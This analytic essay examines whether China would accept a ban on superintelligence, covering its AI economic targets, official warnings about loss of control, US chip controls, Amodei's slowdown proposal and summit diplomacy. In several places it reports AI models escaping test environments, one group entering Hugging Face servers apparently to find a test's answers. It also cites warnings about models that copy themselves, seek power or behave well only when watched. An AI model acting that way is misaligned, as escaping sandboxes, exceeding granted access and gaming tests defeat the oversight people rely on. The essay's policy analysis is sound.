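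The headline targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable the best model is. A ban on public AI services would make the 90 percent target impossible to meet. Under a ban on training new models, companies could keep spreading existing ones through factories and offices for years. The leadership would lose the breakthroughs it wants and perhaps its place among the leading AI countries, but it could still meet most of its published targets.

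### Growth, jobs and local budgets

By 2030 AI-related industries should be worth more than 10 trillion yuan ($1.49 trillion), according to People's Daily, which is the same round number as in the 2017 plan. The newspaper also reports that the AI industry has grown by more than 20 percent a year for several years. If related industries grow at that rate, the forecast implies a rough size for 2025:

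- 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5
- 10 trillion yuan ÷ 2.5 ≈ 4 trillion yuan

China's economy produced about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so AI-related industries would come to roughly 3 percent of it. Their true share is smaller, because industry totals usually include all sales, while GDP includes only the value each company adds. The category can also include carmakers and factories that merely use AI. A sudden stop would therefore not wreck the present economy, but it would damage the leadership's plan for future growth, because China has had few other potential sources of it since the property market collapsed.

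China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to a state internet research centre cited in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The centre also counted 10,740 companies working on large models, agents, robotics and related fields. About three quarters of internet users mainly use AI to ask questions, which a ban on public AI services would interrupt the same day.

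The case for AI as a source of jobs is weaker. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI and related technologies such as robots could displace about 26 percent of existing Chinese jobs over two decades. That would undermine the unwritten bargain in which the Party provides rising living standards and people leave politics to it. A Chinese court has ruled that a company could not fire an employee because AI had taken over the job. Leaders who worried mostly about employment might well want to slow the use of AI, but they could do that without stopping anyone from training it.

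Local governments need new industries because they have lost much of their old income. Their revenue from selling land-use rights fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, according to the finance ministry. The Carnegie Endowment describes debt crises so severe that many local governments could not pay salaries. Between 2013 and 2018, local governments also created an average of 238 venture funds a year to invest public money in start-ups. After the 2017 plan, much of this investment shifted to AI, including in inland regions where private investors seldom go.

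Provinces also pay to attract AI projects. In 2023 Anhui held a national competition for general AI applications with more than 300 teams, and some winners who set up their projects there could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. Nobody has published how much local revenue depends on AI, but it is surely far less than land sales once brought in. Officials have nevertheless told their superiors that AI will fill the gap left by falling land sales, and a ban would leave them unable to explain how they will replace that revenue.

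### Warnings about loss of control

The first detailed official warning about losing control of AI came in a technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee working under the CAC's guidance issued in September 2024. It said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the expanded version of September 2025 describes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before any of this happens, and adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to human survival.

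The framework has no legal force, and two years after officials first described the danger, they had not added it to the safety tests for filing.

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked countries to pay close attention to the risks that arise inside AI systems and from their use, to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Any official can quote this sentence to justify safety work, and many have, because no statement in China carries more authority than Xi's. The words about human control had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, as a duty of the organisations that develop AI.

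The rest of the speech points towards more development. Open cooperation and innovation came first among Xi's four proposals, and safety came second. Right after the sentence on human control, Xi objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. Chinese leaders usually complain about American chip controls in these terms.

A week later the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published a commentary on an accident in the United States. In mid-July two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a cybersecurity test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. The commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) by Zhong Yan, accepts that loss of control is a real risk and cites the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. But Zhong says that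 refusing to develop or use AI is not an option, and blames the accident partly on Washington's lack of attention to safety.

Officials grew more specific on 1 September, when Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, named five groups of AI risks at a press conference (央视新闻, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). Wang said that the risk of extreme loss of control was emerging and needed great vigilance, and pointed to models that had escaped test environments and attacked real systems. The list also included a fall in demand for traditional labour and "technological hegemony", meaning American export controls.

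Chen Yixin's essay followed on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine linked to the CAC. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence work, so the essay is good evidence of what the security services worry about. It describes six risks in this order, according to 格隆汇's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and fake accounts to attack the political system.
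2. AI could find and exploit software flaws automatically. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies could collect secrets, and Chinese users could leak them to foreign AI products.
4. Some countries could use their lead in AI to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and outdated laws could disrupt social order.
6. AI could transform warfare.

Chen's six risks do not include loss of control over AI. An unstoppable superintelligence would threaten the Party's rule more than any rumour, but the political risk he describes is people using AI against the Party. He also calls for treating AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the baseline, in Cowhig's translation. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) notes that Chen tied the proposals to the security reforms in the five-year plan.

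The starkest warning appeared in the print edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan. The author sees signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints. The article warns that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording is unlikely to have been an editorial oversight.

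Qing Yuan devotes only one sentence to this, at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The proposed remedies are mild compared with these dangers. Qing Yuan wants countries to set safety red lines that nobody may cross, but to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because governments distrust each other, Qing Yuan would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would be unlikely to start there.

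| Text | How authoritative it is | What it contains on loss of control | What the author asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Technical guidance without penalties | AI that leaps in ability, copies itself and seeks power | Safeguards against loss of control |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | The highest | A short demand for human control | Open innovation, laws, monitoring, emergency response |
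| Chen's essay, September 2026 | A minister, on the concerns of the security services | Not among the six risks | Stronger security and self-reliance |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | The Party's main theory journal, but not signed by a leader | An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival | Red lines, and room for industry to experiment |

None of these authors asks for slower development, and neither do the Chinese experts debating AI in the state press, though some come closer. Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, wrote in People's Daily on 1 December that safety requirements should cover every stage of a model's life, starting with research and development. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) also calls for audit records and human backup for high-risk systems. If regulators adopted the idea, they would get the view into training that they now lack.

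Fang Binxing, the engineer known for building China's internet censorship system, proposed four limits on AI in a speech on 20 November. An AI may plan but not rewrite its final goals, and may improve itself but not approve its own evolution. It may use resources and tools but not set up its own cycle of expansion or widen its own permissions, according to 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026). Under these limits, a laboratory could still build a superintelligence if a person signed off on each step.

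Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, rejects both the race for higher scores and the calls for a pause, because both sides argue only about how capable AI should become. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026), Fan asks whether people can observe a general AI, trace its actions and restrain it. Fan thinks adding guardrails after the system is built is unreliable, since a model may behave well only when it detects monitoring. This position implies a conditional ban on using any general AI that nobody knows how to restrain, though Fan does not call it a ban and does not propose limits on training.

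### How analysts read the documents

Many foreign commentators think Beijing cares about spreading AI through the economy and has little interest in superintelligence. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) gives a common version of this view in its title. The AI Plus targets are the best evidence for it. Yang's essay also fits, because it describes AI as a tool that extends human abilities and dismisses talk of a new kind of mind. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has a similar impression of Chinese companies, which is that they have come to believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI) but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive is a clear exception, since he named superintelligence as the company's goal in 2025.

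Beijing also seems to want more from AI than factories need, so a ban on superintelligence might mean giving up something it wants. Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory in both 2018 and 2025, which goes well beyond industrial uses. State media also celebrate scale. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presents Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The government would have little reason to boast about this if it did not care about frontier AI.

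Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, argues that China's leadership wants both widespread use of AI and AGI, and sees no conflict between them. In this account, companies and ministries spread the technology, which brings in money and political support for AGI research. Johnson points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and two ministries backed from 2020, and to an AGI programme that Shanghai announced in April 2025.

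The local documents support Johnson well, but the national ones do so less clearly. Johnson calls the AI Plus goals "AGI-linked" and its technologies "AGI-adjacent", conceding that the link is partly an interpretation. Alibaba's ambitions don't establish what the leadership wants. Johnson leaves out stronger evidence from April 2023, when the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, according to the official summary of its meeting. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but many officials also used it for general-purpose models like ChatGPT. The leadership clearly wants powerful general models, but whether it has decided to build machines that outperform people at everything is much less certain.

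According to a 2024 ASPI article, Xi wants AI to transform the economy and the armed forces, but the Party's censorship and caution hold companies back. ASPI calls the Party's obsession with security "a straitjacket it chooses to wear", one that Beijing can loosen at any time. This closely matches Chen's formula, in which innovation is the engine and security is the baseline.

ASPI's prediction has held up less well than its description, because control has apparently slowed the industry much less than ASPI feared. Chinese authorities have written around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily. Over roughly the same period, the number of users rose fast and Chinese open models led the world in downloads. This matters for a ban because leaders who believe they can have both safety and speed see no need to choose between them.

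Matt Sheehan, who mapped the AI bureaucracy for American officials, thinks concern about catastrophe is rising. According to jacquesthibs, he called the article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The sequence of texts supports his view, since the warning appeared in a standards committee's framework in 2024 and in *Qiushi* by late 2026. But jacquesthibs also notes that some people may read the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers translate the key phrase more loosely as "intelligence burst".

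The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, had warned against this kind of reading in July 2025. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use political security often comes first. The group tested three approved Chinese models, which their developers had made "safe" in the sense that Chinese regulators test for. When asked to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's named some but also added praise.

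This warning is fair for Chen's essay and the filing tests, but it does not apply to the *Qiushi* article, which discusses human survival plainly. Both views can be right, since the party-state is large enough for the security services to fear rumours while Party theorists begin to fear AI itself. However, Sheehan's evidence does not include any change in behaviour. One month before the article appeared, the commerce ministry proposed automatic licences for the open release of powerful models.

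The texts best support a mixture of ASPI's description and the trend Sheehan describes. Leaders want AI to advance quickly under the Party's supervision, and they have started to take loss of control seriously as a risk to manage. They also tend to describe loss of control as a fault of American companies. Wang Lihong's examples, the accident Zhong Yan cites and the models on Chen's list are all foreign.

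### What could reverse the priorities

China has paused industries that its leaders prized. On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks of existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, in eastern China, and 40 people died. Within three weeks the State Council suspended approvals of new railway projects and ordered trains to run more slowly. China has since built the world's largest high-speed rail network and is building more reactors than any other country.

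The pauses in new nuclear and rail projects are better guides than the tutoring ban to how Beijing might treat AI after an accident, because the leadership wanted both industries to succeed. The pauses came within days or weeks and lasted a year or two, and existing reactors and trains kept running. In both cases officials could stop new projects by withholding approval. AI training needs no approval now, so officials would have to create that requirement.

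China's leaders did not announce a pause after either of two AI accidents in 2026. OpenAI's models escaped in July, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Nobody died, both events happened abroad, and the Chinese model escaped during a foreign government's test. An accident that killed people in a Chinese city, or a model that copied itself out of a laboratory in Hangzhou and could not be found, would be much harder for leaders to treat as someone else's problem. The 2025 emergency plan would give officials a procedure for the first days.

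A threat to the Party's rule would probably bring a faster response than an accident, but the response might not address the danger. If protesters used chatbots to organise, or a foreign agency flooded Chinese social media with convincing fakes, the CAC would target public services, foreign models and anonymous accounts. The leadership could do this while telling laboratories to build better models for detecting the next campaign. Theft of a powerful model or its use in a large cyberattack would more likely lead to a ban on releasing weights. Officials would turn their attention to training only if they blamed an event on how a model was developed rather than on its users.

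Leaders might also come to see superintelligence as a rival for power. A private company that owned a system far more capable than the state's advisers would have the kind of independence that the Party refused to tolerate in Ant Group. This argument does not appear openly in official texts, but it follows from things the Party already believes, and Xi could accept it without accepting foreign warnings about extinction. It could equally lead him to nationalise the work and continue the training under state control.

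Mass unemployment is the slowest of the possible triggers for a ban. Leaders would probably respond first with court rulings, retraining and limits on dismissals, and perhaps by postponing the 90 percent target. Stopping new models would help only if people were losing jobs because models kept getting better.

Beijing can abandon a central policy quickly, even after Xi has personally committed to it. In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the Zero Covid lockdowns, which Xi had defended for almost three years. On 7 December the government dropped most of the rules, though the spread of the virus and the weak economy may have mattered more than the protests.

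### A public that cannot campaign

Public anger can push a democratic government to restrict a technology, but people in China can hardly organise such anger. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, explains that since 2012 the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. China has no independent unions, parents' groups or digital rights campaigns that could turn complaints about AI into pressure. Censors have removed articles that warned about damage to creative work or asked the government to allow foreign AI tools.

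People can complain about scams and lost jobs, especially if they present the complaint as support for responsible regulation, but the authorities censor some criticism of state control. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national internet identity would extend state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account.

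Surveys suggest that China's leaders have less public opposition to AI to suppress than their American counterparts would. In a KPMG study of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang cautions against taking this at face value, because the state decides what people in China can read. The Chinese figure could fall quickly after an accident that censors failed to hide.

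The lack of public debate makes a ban easier to impose, because users and voters could not organize to defend AI, though companies and provinces would still lobby. It also removes one way leaders might learn that they need a ban. Beijing has acted quickly against products it considers socially harmful, such as chatbots that foster emotional dependence, but it decides for itself which harms count. Officials and advisers would have to make the case to Xi for stopping superintelligence, and the advisers who write about the danger in the state press are asking for human sign-off and better monitoring.

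## Competition with the United States and the conditions for restraint

Even if Xi came to fear superintelligence, a ban in China alone would leave American companies free to build it. A machine that escaped from a laboratory in California would be as dangerous in Shanghai as one that escaped in Hangzhou. China would bear all the losses from stopping but remove only part of the danger. It would also fall further behind in a technology that Xi has treated as an area of international competition since 2018.

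### How far behind China is

The United States leads China by months in AI models and by much more in computing power. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. Companies in both countries have unreleased models, so nobody outside them knows the exact gap.

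People tend to describe the gap between American and Chinese AI in ways that suit their policy. Trump, who opposes slowing down, told reporters in September that the United States was "leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, wants strict chip controls and describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable.

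Leading Chinese developers have been less confident than the state press. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Zhipu's Tang Jie said the gap might be widening.

The gap in computing power gives China reason to worry. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. The comparison overstates the difference between the two countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies own or rent many of its chips. Anthropic explains why Chinese models are close to American ones partly by smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and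 partly by distillation. That leaves out good engineering, such as the methods that let DeepSeek train V3 on 2,048 chips.

If China alone halted advanced AI development for a year, its 7-month gap with the United States would widen to 19 months, assuming both countries otherwise progressed at the same speed. Chinese developers could probably make up some of this afterwards, since followers can copy what leaders have found. But no Chinese official could promise Xi that they would, especially if American companies had used the year to get better chips and automate more of their research.

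### American chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of advanced AI chips in 2022, and it tightened the rules in each of the next three years. It then agreed to license Nvidia's H200. It tightened controls again just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new controls among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

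These controls directly affect Chinese developers. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. The controls have also strengthened the case for self-reliance.

American export controls on chips also affect how Chinese officials interpret any American proposal to slow down AI development. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap. An official in Beijing who reads this knows that influential Americans want China to stay behind, and could easily see a proposed pause as another way to keep it there. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that American pressure risks a conflict and undermines progress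 towards a global framework for AI safety.

Chip controls may have helped safety by limiting how many companies can train the largest models. Washington could also offer to ease them in a negotiation. But as long as the United States uses the controls to widen its lead, Beijing has little reason to doubt that a slowdown is meant to protect that lead.

### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's replies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose plan combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which Amodei took as a sign that a more capable group of agents could take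 over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

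Amodei called this "pacing" and said it did not mean halting training. The aim was to gain perhaps an extra year or two to study current models and fix their faults before AI reached critical levels of ability.

The plan depends on China even in its second step. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei limiting any American slowdown to the lead that American companies have over authoritarian countries. He argued that a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead, and that they could then come to dominate democracies militarily. With a lead of about seven months, American companies could slow by at most seven months, well short of the hoped-for year or two. A wider lead would allow a longer slowdown, so chip controls are partly a safety measure in this plan.

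Amodei wanted Washington to keep powerful chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands. He also wanted it to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In the essay, he predicted that such measures would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", and he accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

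A reader in Beijing would see American companies slowing down voluntarily while Chinese companies were forced to, leaving China further behind. The replies came within two days.

| Who replied | Main objection | Against slowing, or against the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" harm global governance | Possibly both |
| Commerce ministry | The essay proves that the United States seeks "technological hegemony" | The terms |
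| *Global Times* editorial | A "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China | The terms |
| Xiang Ligang, technology commentator | Amodei wants to cooperate with China and restrict it at the same time | The terms |
| Liu Shaoshan, robotics researcher in Shenzhen | AI companies gain status and value by making AI seem dangerous | The company's motives |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open-source models | The company's motives |

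The last three spoke to the *Global Times*, and People's Daily carried the report as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liu, who once worked with Amodei, also warned people to take the long-term risks seriously. No one argued in the six replies that a joint slowdown on equal terms would be wrong.

The foreign ministry came closest to rejecting a slowdown as such. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Reuters journalist asked the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down. Guo answered that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development". The charge of "fear-mongering" is an objection to claims about AI's danger and has nothing to do with chips. Guo did not add that China would consider slowing down together with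 others, though he could easily have done so. The July commentary on the website of *Qiushi* had also ruled out refusing to develop AI, seven weeks before Amodei's essay.

In its reply, the commerce ministry also treated a plan from a chief executive's personal essay as if it came from the White House, Stan observes. Trump had played down the calls for a slowdown on the Sunday, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reports. The ministry was probably still angry that three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers the previous week of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. It had replied to them that many companies use the technique and that Washington wanted a monopoly.

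Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported a ban that wasn't tied to chip controls. In October 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. They don't speak for the government, but their support shows that the idea is acceptable to respected people in China. Beijing would have rejected the terms in Amodei's essay whatever officials thought of slowing down, so the replies to it are poor evidence of how they would treat a fairer offer.

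Neither side has moved much since. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked the United States to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

Some American critics also doubt that a larger lead would make anyone safer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop alone, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that raised the possibility of Beijing acting against Taiwan or trying to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Fear of an American lead could also make Chinese leaders more interested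 in a ban on both sides, if they believed the United States would comply.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the AI dialogue they agreed on in May held its first session before Xi reached Washington.

On 24 September, before the main talks in Washington, Trump said superintelligence would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He said this was China's position too. That same day, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump may have misdescribed Xi's position, but the two statements do not strictly conflict, because Xi did not propose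 any limit on development.

The two governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on communication in military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. An incident channel lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

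According to CBS News, the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". When Trump talks about superintelligence, he may therefore mean any AI, including a chatbot. Readers who use the word for machines far beyond human ability could mistake an ordinary trade remark for an offer to negotiate a ban.

The Shenzhen meeting took place on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC) and lasted about an hour. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Outside China, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) emphasised the disagreement, while BigGo Finance emphasised a deal.

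| Subject | Xinhua | Accounts from outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Xi on AI | Both countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's security risks and keep it under human control | The same |
| Trump on AI | Both should cooperate more on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" | Global regulation could hold back innovation; he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but did not define it |
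| Agreement on AI | None | "Minimum guardrails", in BigGo Finance only |
| American chip curbs | No mention | Tightened just before the meeting |

A financial news aggregator reported the "minimum guardrails" without explaining what they would be. Xinhua had good reason to publicise an agreement on a subject that Xi had raised himself, so its silence suggests that the two leaders signed nothing. In Xinhua's account, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" throughout and only Trump speaks of "super intelligence", which makes the September agreement on vocabulary look one-sided.

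Trump could reject global rules and still accept guardrails with China. EconoTimes reports that he rejected global rules at the APEC leaders' meeting, where most of the economies present have no frontier developer. Guardrails agreed with Xi would bind only the two countries that matter most, and a ban adopted by both would suit such an agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

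### The case for a matched ban

A ban that both countries observed would remove the strongest Chinese objection, which is that China would stop while its rival continued. It might even suit China better than the present race. If the gap in computing power doubles in a year, as the estimate Anthropic cites implies, China will probably fall further behind and would therefore gain more than the United States from stopping early. If AI now speeds up its own development, as Amodei claims, the argument is stronger, because each month of lag represents more progress. China could also still meet most of its AI Plus targets under a training ban.

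The main difficulty, according to Salib (2026) in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Whether a matched ban would put China in that position depends on the ban's terms.

- **Everyone stops on the same day.** Chinese companies would stay about seven months behind for as long as the ban lasted. This is the version that Beijing is most likely to refuse.
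- **Everyone stops at the same level.** If the two countries set the limit at the ability of the best American models, American companies would stop at once, and Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. At the present pace that would take them about seven months, after which neither side would lead. American companies would have to wait while their rivals caught up, and Trump's remarks suggest that he would refuse this version.
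- **Everyone slows down.** Both countries would keep building, but more slowly. China would probably stay behind, and the danger would arrive later instead of not at all.

Negotiators could write the second version as a limit on training computation. Officials in both countries have already used a threshold of 10^26 operations. But training methods improve each year, so developers can get a stronger model from the same computation. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and any Chinese developer that had learned to do more with fewer chips would keep an advantage under it.

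Salib proposes that the United States threaten to slow China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. This is a more promising use of chip controls than Amodei's, because China would get something for its restraint. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute questioned the alternative, asking, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" But China might value the offer less than Americans assume. Beijing is already turning away H200s that Washington has licensed, so a promise of more Nvidia chips would not tempt it much. It would probably value chipmaking equipment more, but American officials would be far more reluctant to give that up, because China would keep the factories if the deal collapsed.

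In late 2026 the United States was the more obvious obstacle to a matched ban. Xi asked for coordination on safety at two summits, and Trump refused to slow down. As long as the Americans refuse, Xi can ask for human control of AI without his government having to work out what China would give up for it. A specific American offer would be the first real test of China's willingness, and nobody has made one.

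### What each side could check

Proposals for a treaty against superintelligence usually cap the computation used for training, track AI chips and monitor their use. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Washington use the AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and prepare ways to verify them. It also cites a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

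The table estimates what each country could find out about the other today, without new inspections.

| What needs checking | The United States looking at China | China looking at the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images | Satellite images, company filings, local planning records |
| Number of chips | Nvidia's sales records; little on Huawei's chips or smuggled ones | Company accounts and press reports |
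| What the chips are doing | Almost nothing, except through intelligence work | Leaks, lawsuits, employees who speak out, published work by outside evaluators |
| Military computing | Satellite images and intelligence work | The same |

China could monitor American AI development more easily than the United States could monitor China's, because American employees, journalists and courts reveal a great deal, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret training run would risk prosecution for leaking state secrets. Amodei's first step would open American companies further by letting embedded evaluators such as METR, an American testing group, observe their training processes. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. But Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American organisation's word about American companies. Both governments would probably need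 inspectors from each other or from an international body, and each would suspect those inspectors of stealing technology.

China has admitted foreign inspectors to declared chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the late 1990s, and it also admits the International Atomic Energy Agency to nuclear plants. The chemical convention applies the same inspection rules to China and the United States, which is encouraging for an AI ban matched by the United States. But data centres would be harder to inspect, because inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same machines, whereas chemical inspectors look for a few known substances.

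### Whether China's promise would last

Beijing's ability to stop its companies in days would help at the start of a matched ban with the United States, since it could show results quickly and American doubters would have less time to abandon the deal. Afterwards that speed would become a worry, because Beijing could restart the companies just as quickly and no Chinese court, parliament or newspaper could hold the leadership to its promise.

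Earlier promises had mixed results. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, though the drop had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By November 2018, during a trade war, a senior official of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The hacking was easy to resume and the hackers were hard to identify, and the same would be true of a secret training run and its engineers.

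China has kept its promise on nuclear testing much longer. It announced a moratorium in July 1996 and has not openly tested a weapon since. In February 2026 American officials accused it of a small secret test in 2020, which Beijing denied. The international monitoring network could not confirm the accusation even with hundreds of stations around the world, and no comparable network exists for AI.

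The United States can also abandon its commitments suddenly. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after the United States had negotiated it, and a president elected in 2028 could do the same to an AI agreement. Chinese negotiators would have as much reason as American negotiators to ask for safeguards.

Both sides would want to know how long the other would need to build a banned model after walking out. Horinger, with about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, would take perhaps three weeks to do 10^26 operations, so the American site would need:

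- 21 days × 0.07 ≈ 1.5 days

Real training runs take longer than this because engineers must prepare data and fix faults. Still, monthly inspections would come too late in either country, and the United States could break out of a ban far faster than China. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on continuous monitoring, or on keeping chips idle or under joint supervision, which would take longer to undo than an order. A State Council decision and a ratified treaty would make a Chinese reversal more visible but would not prevent it.

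### Human control of nuclear weapons

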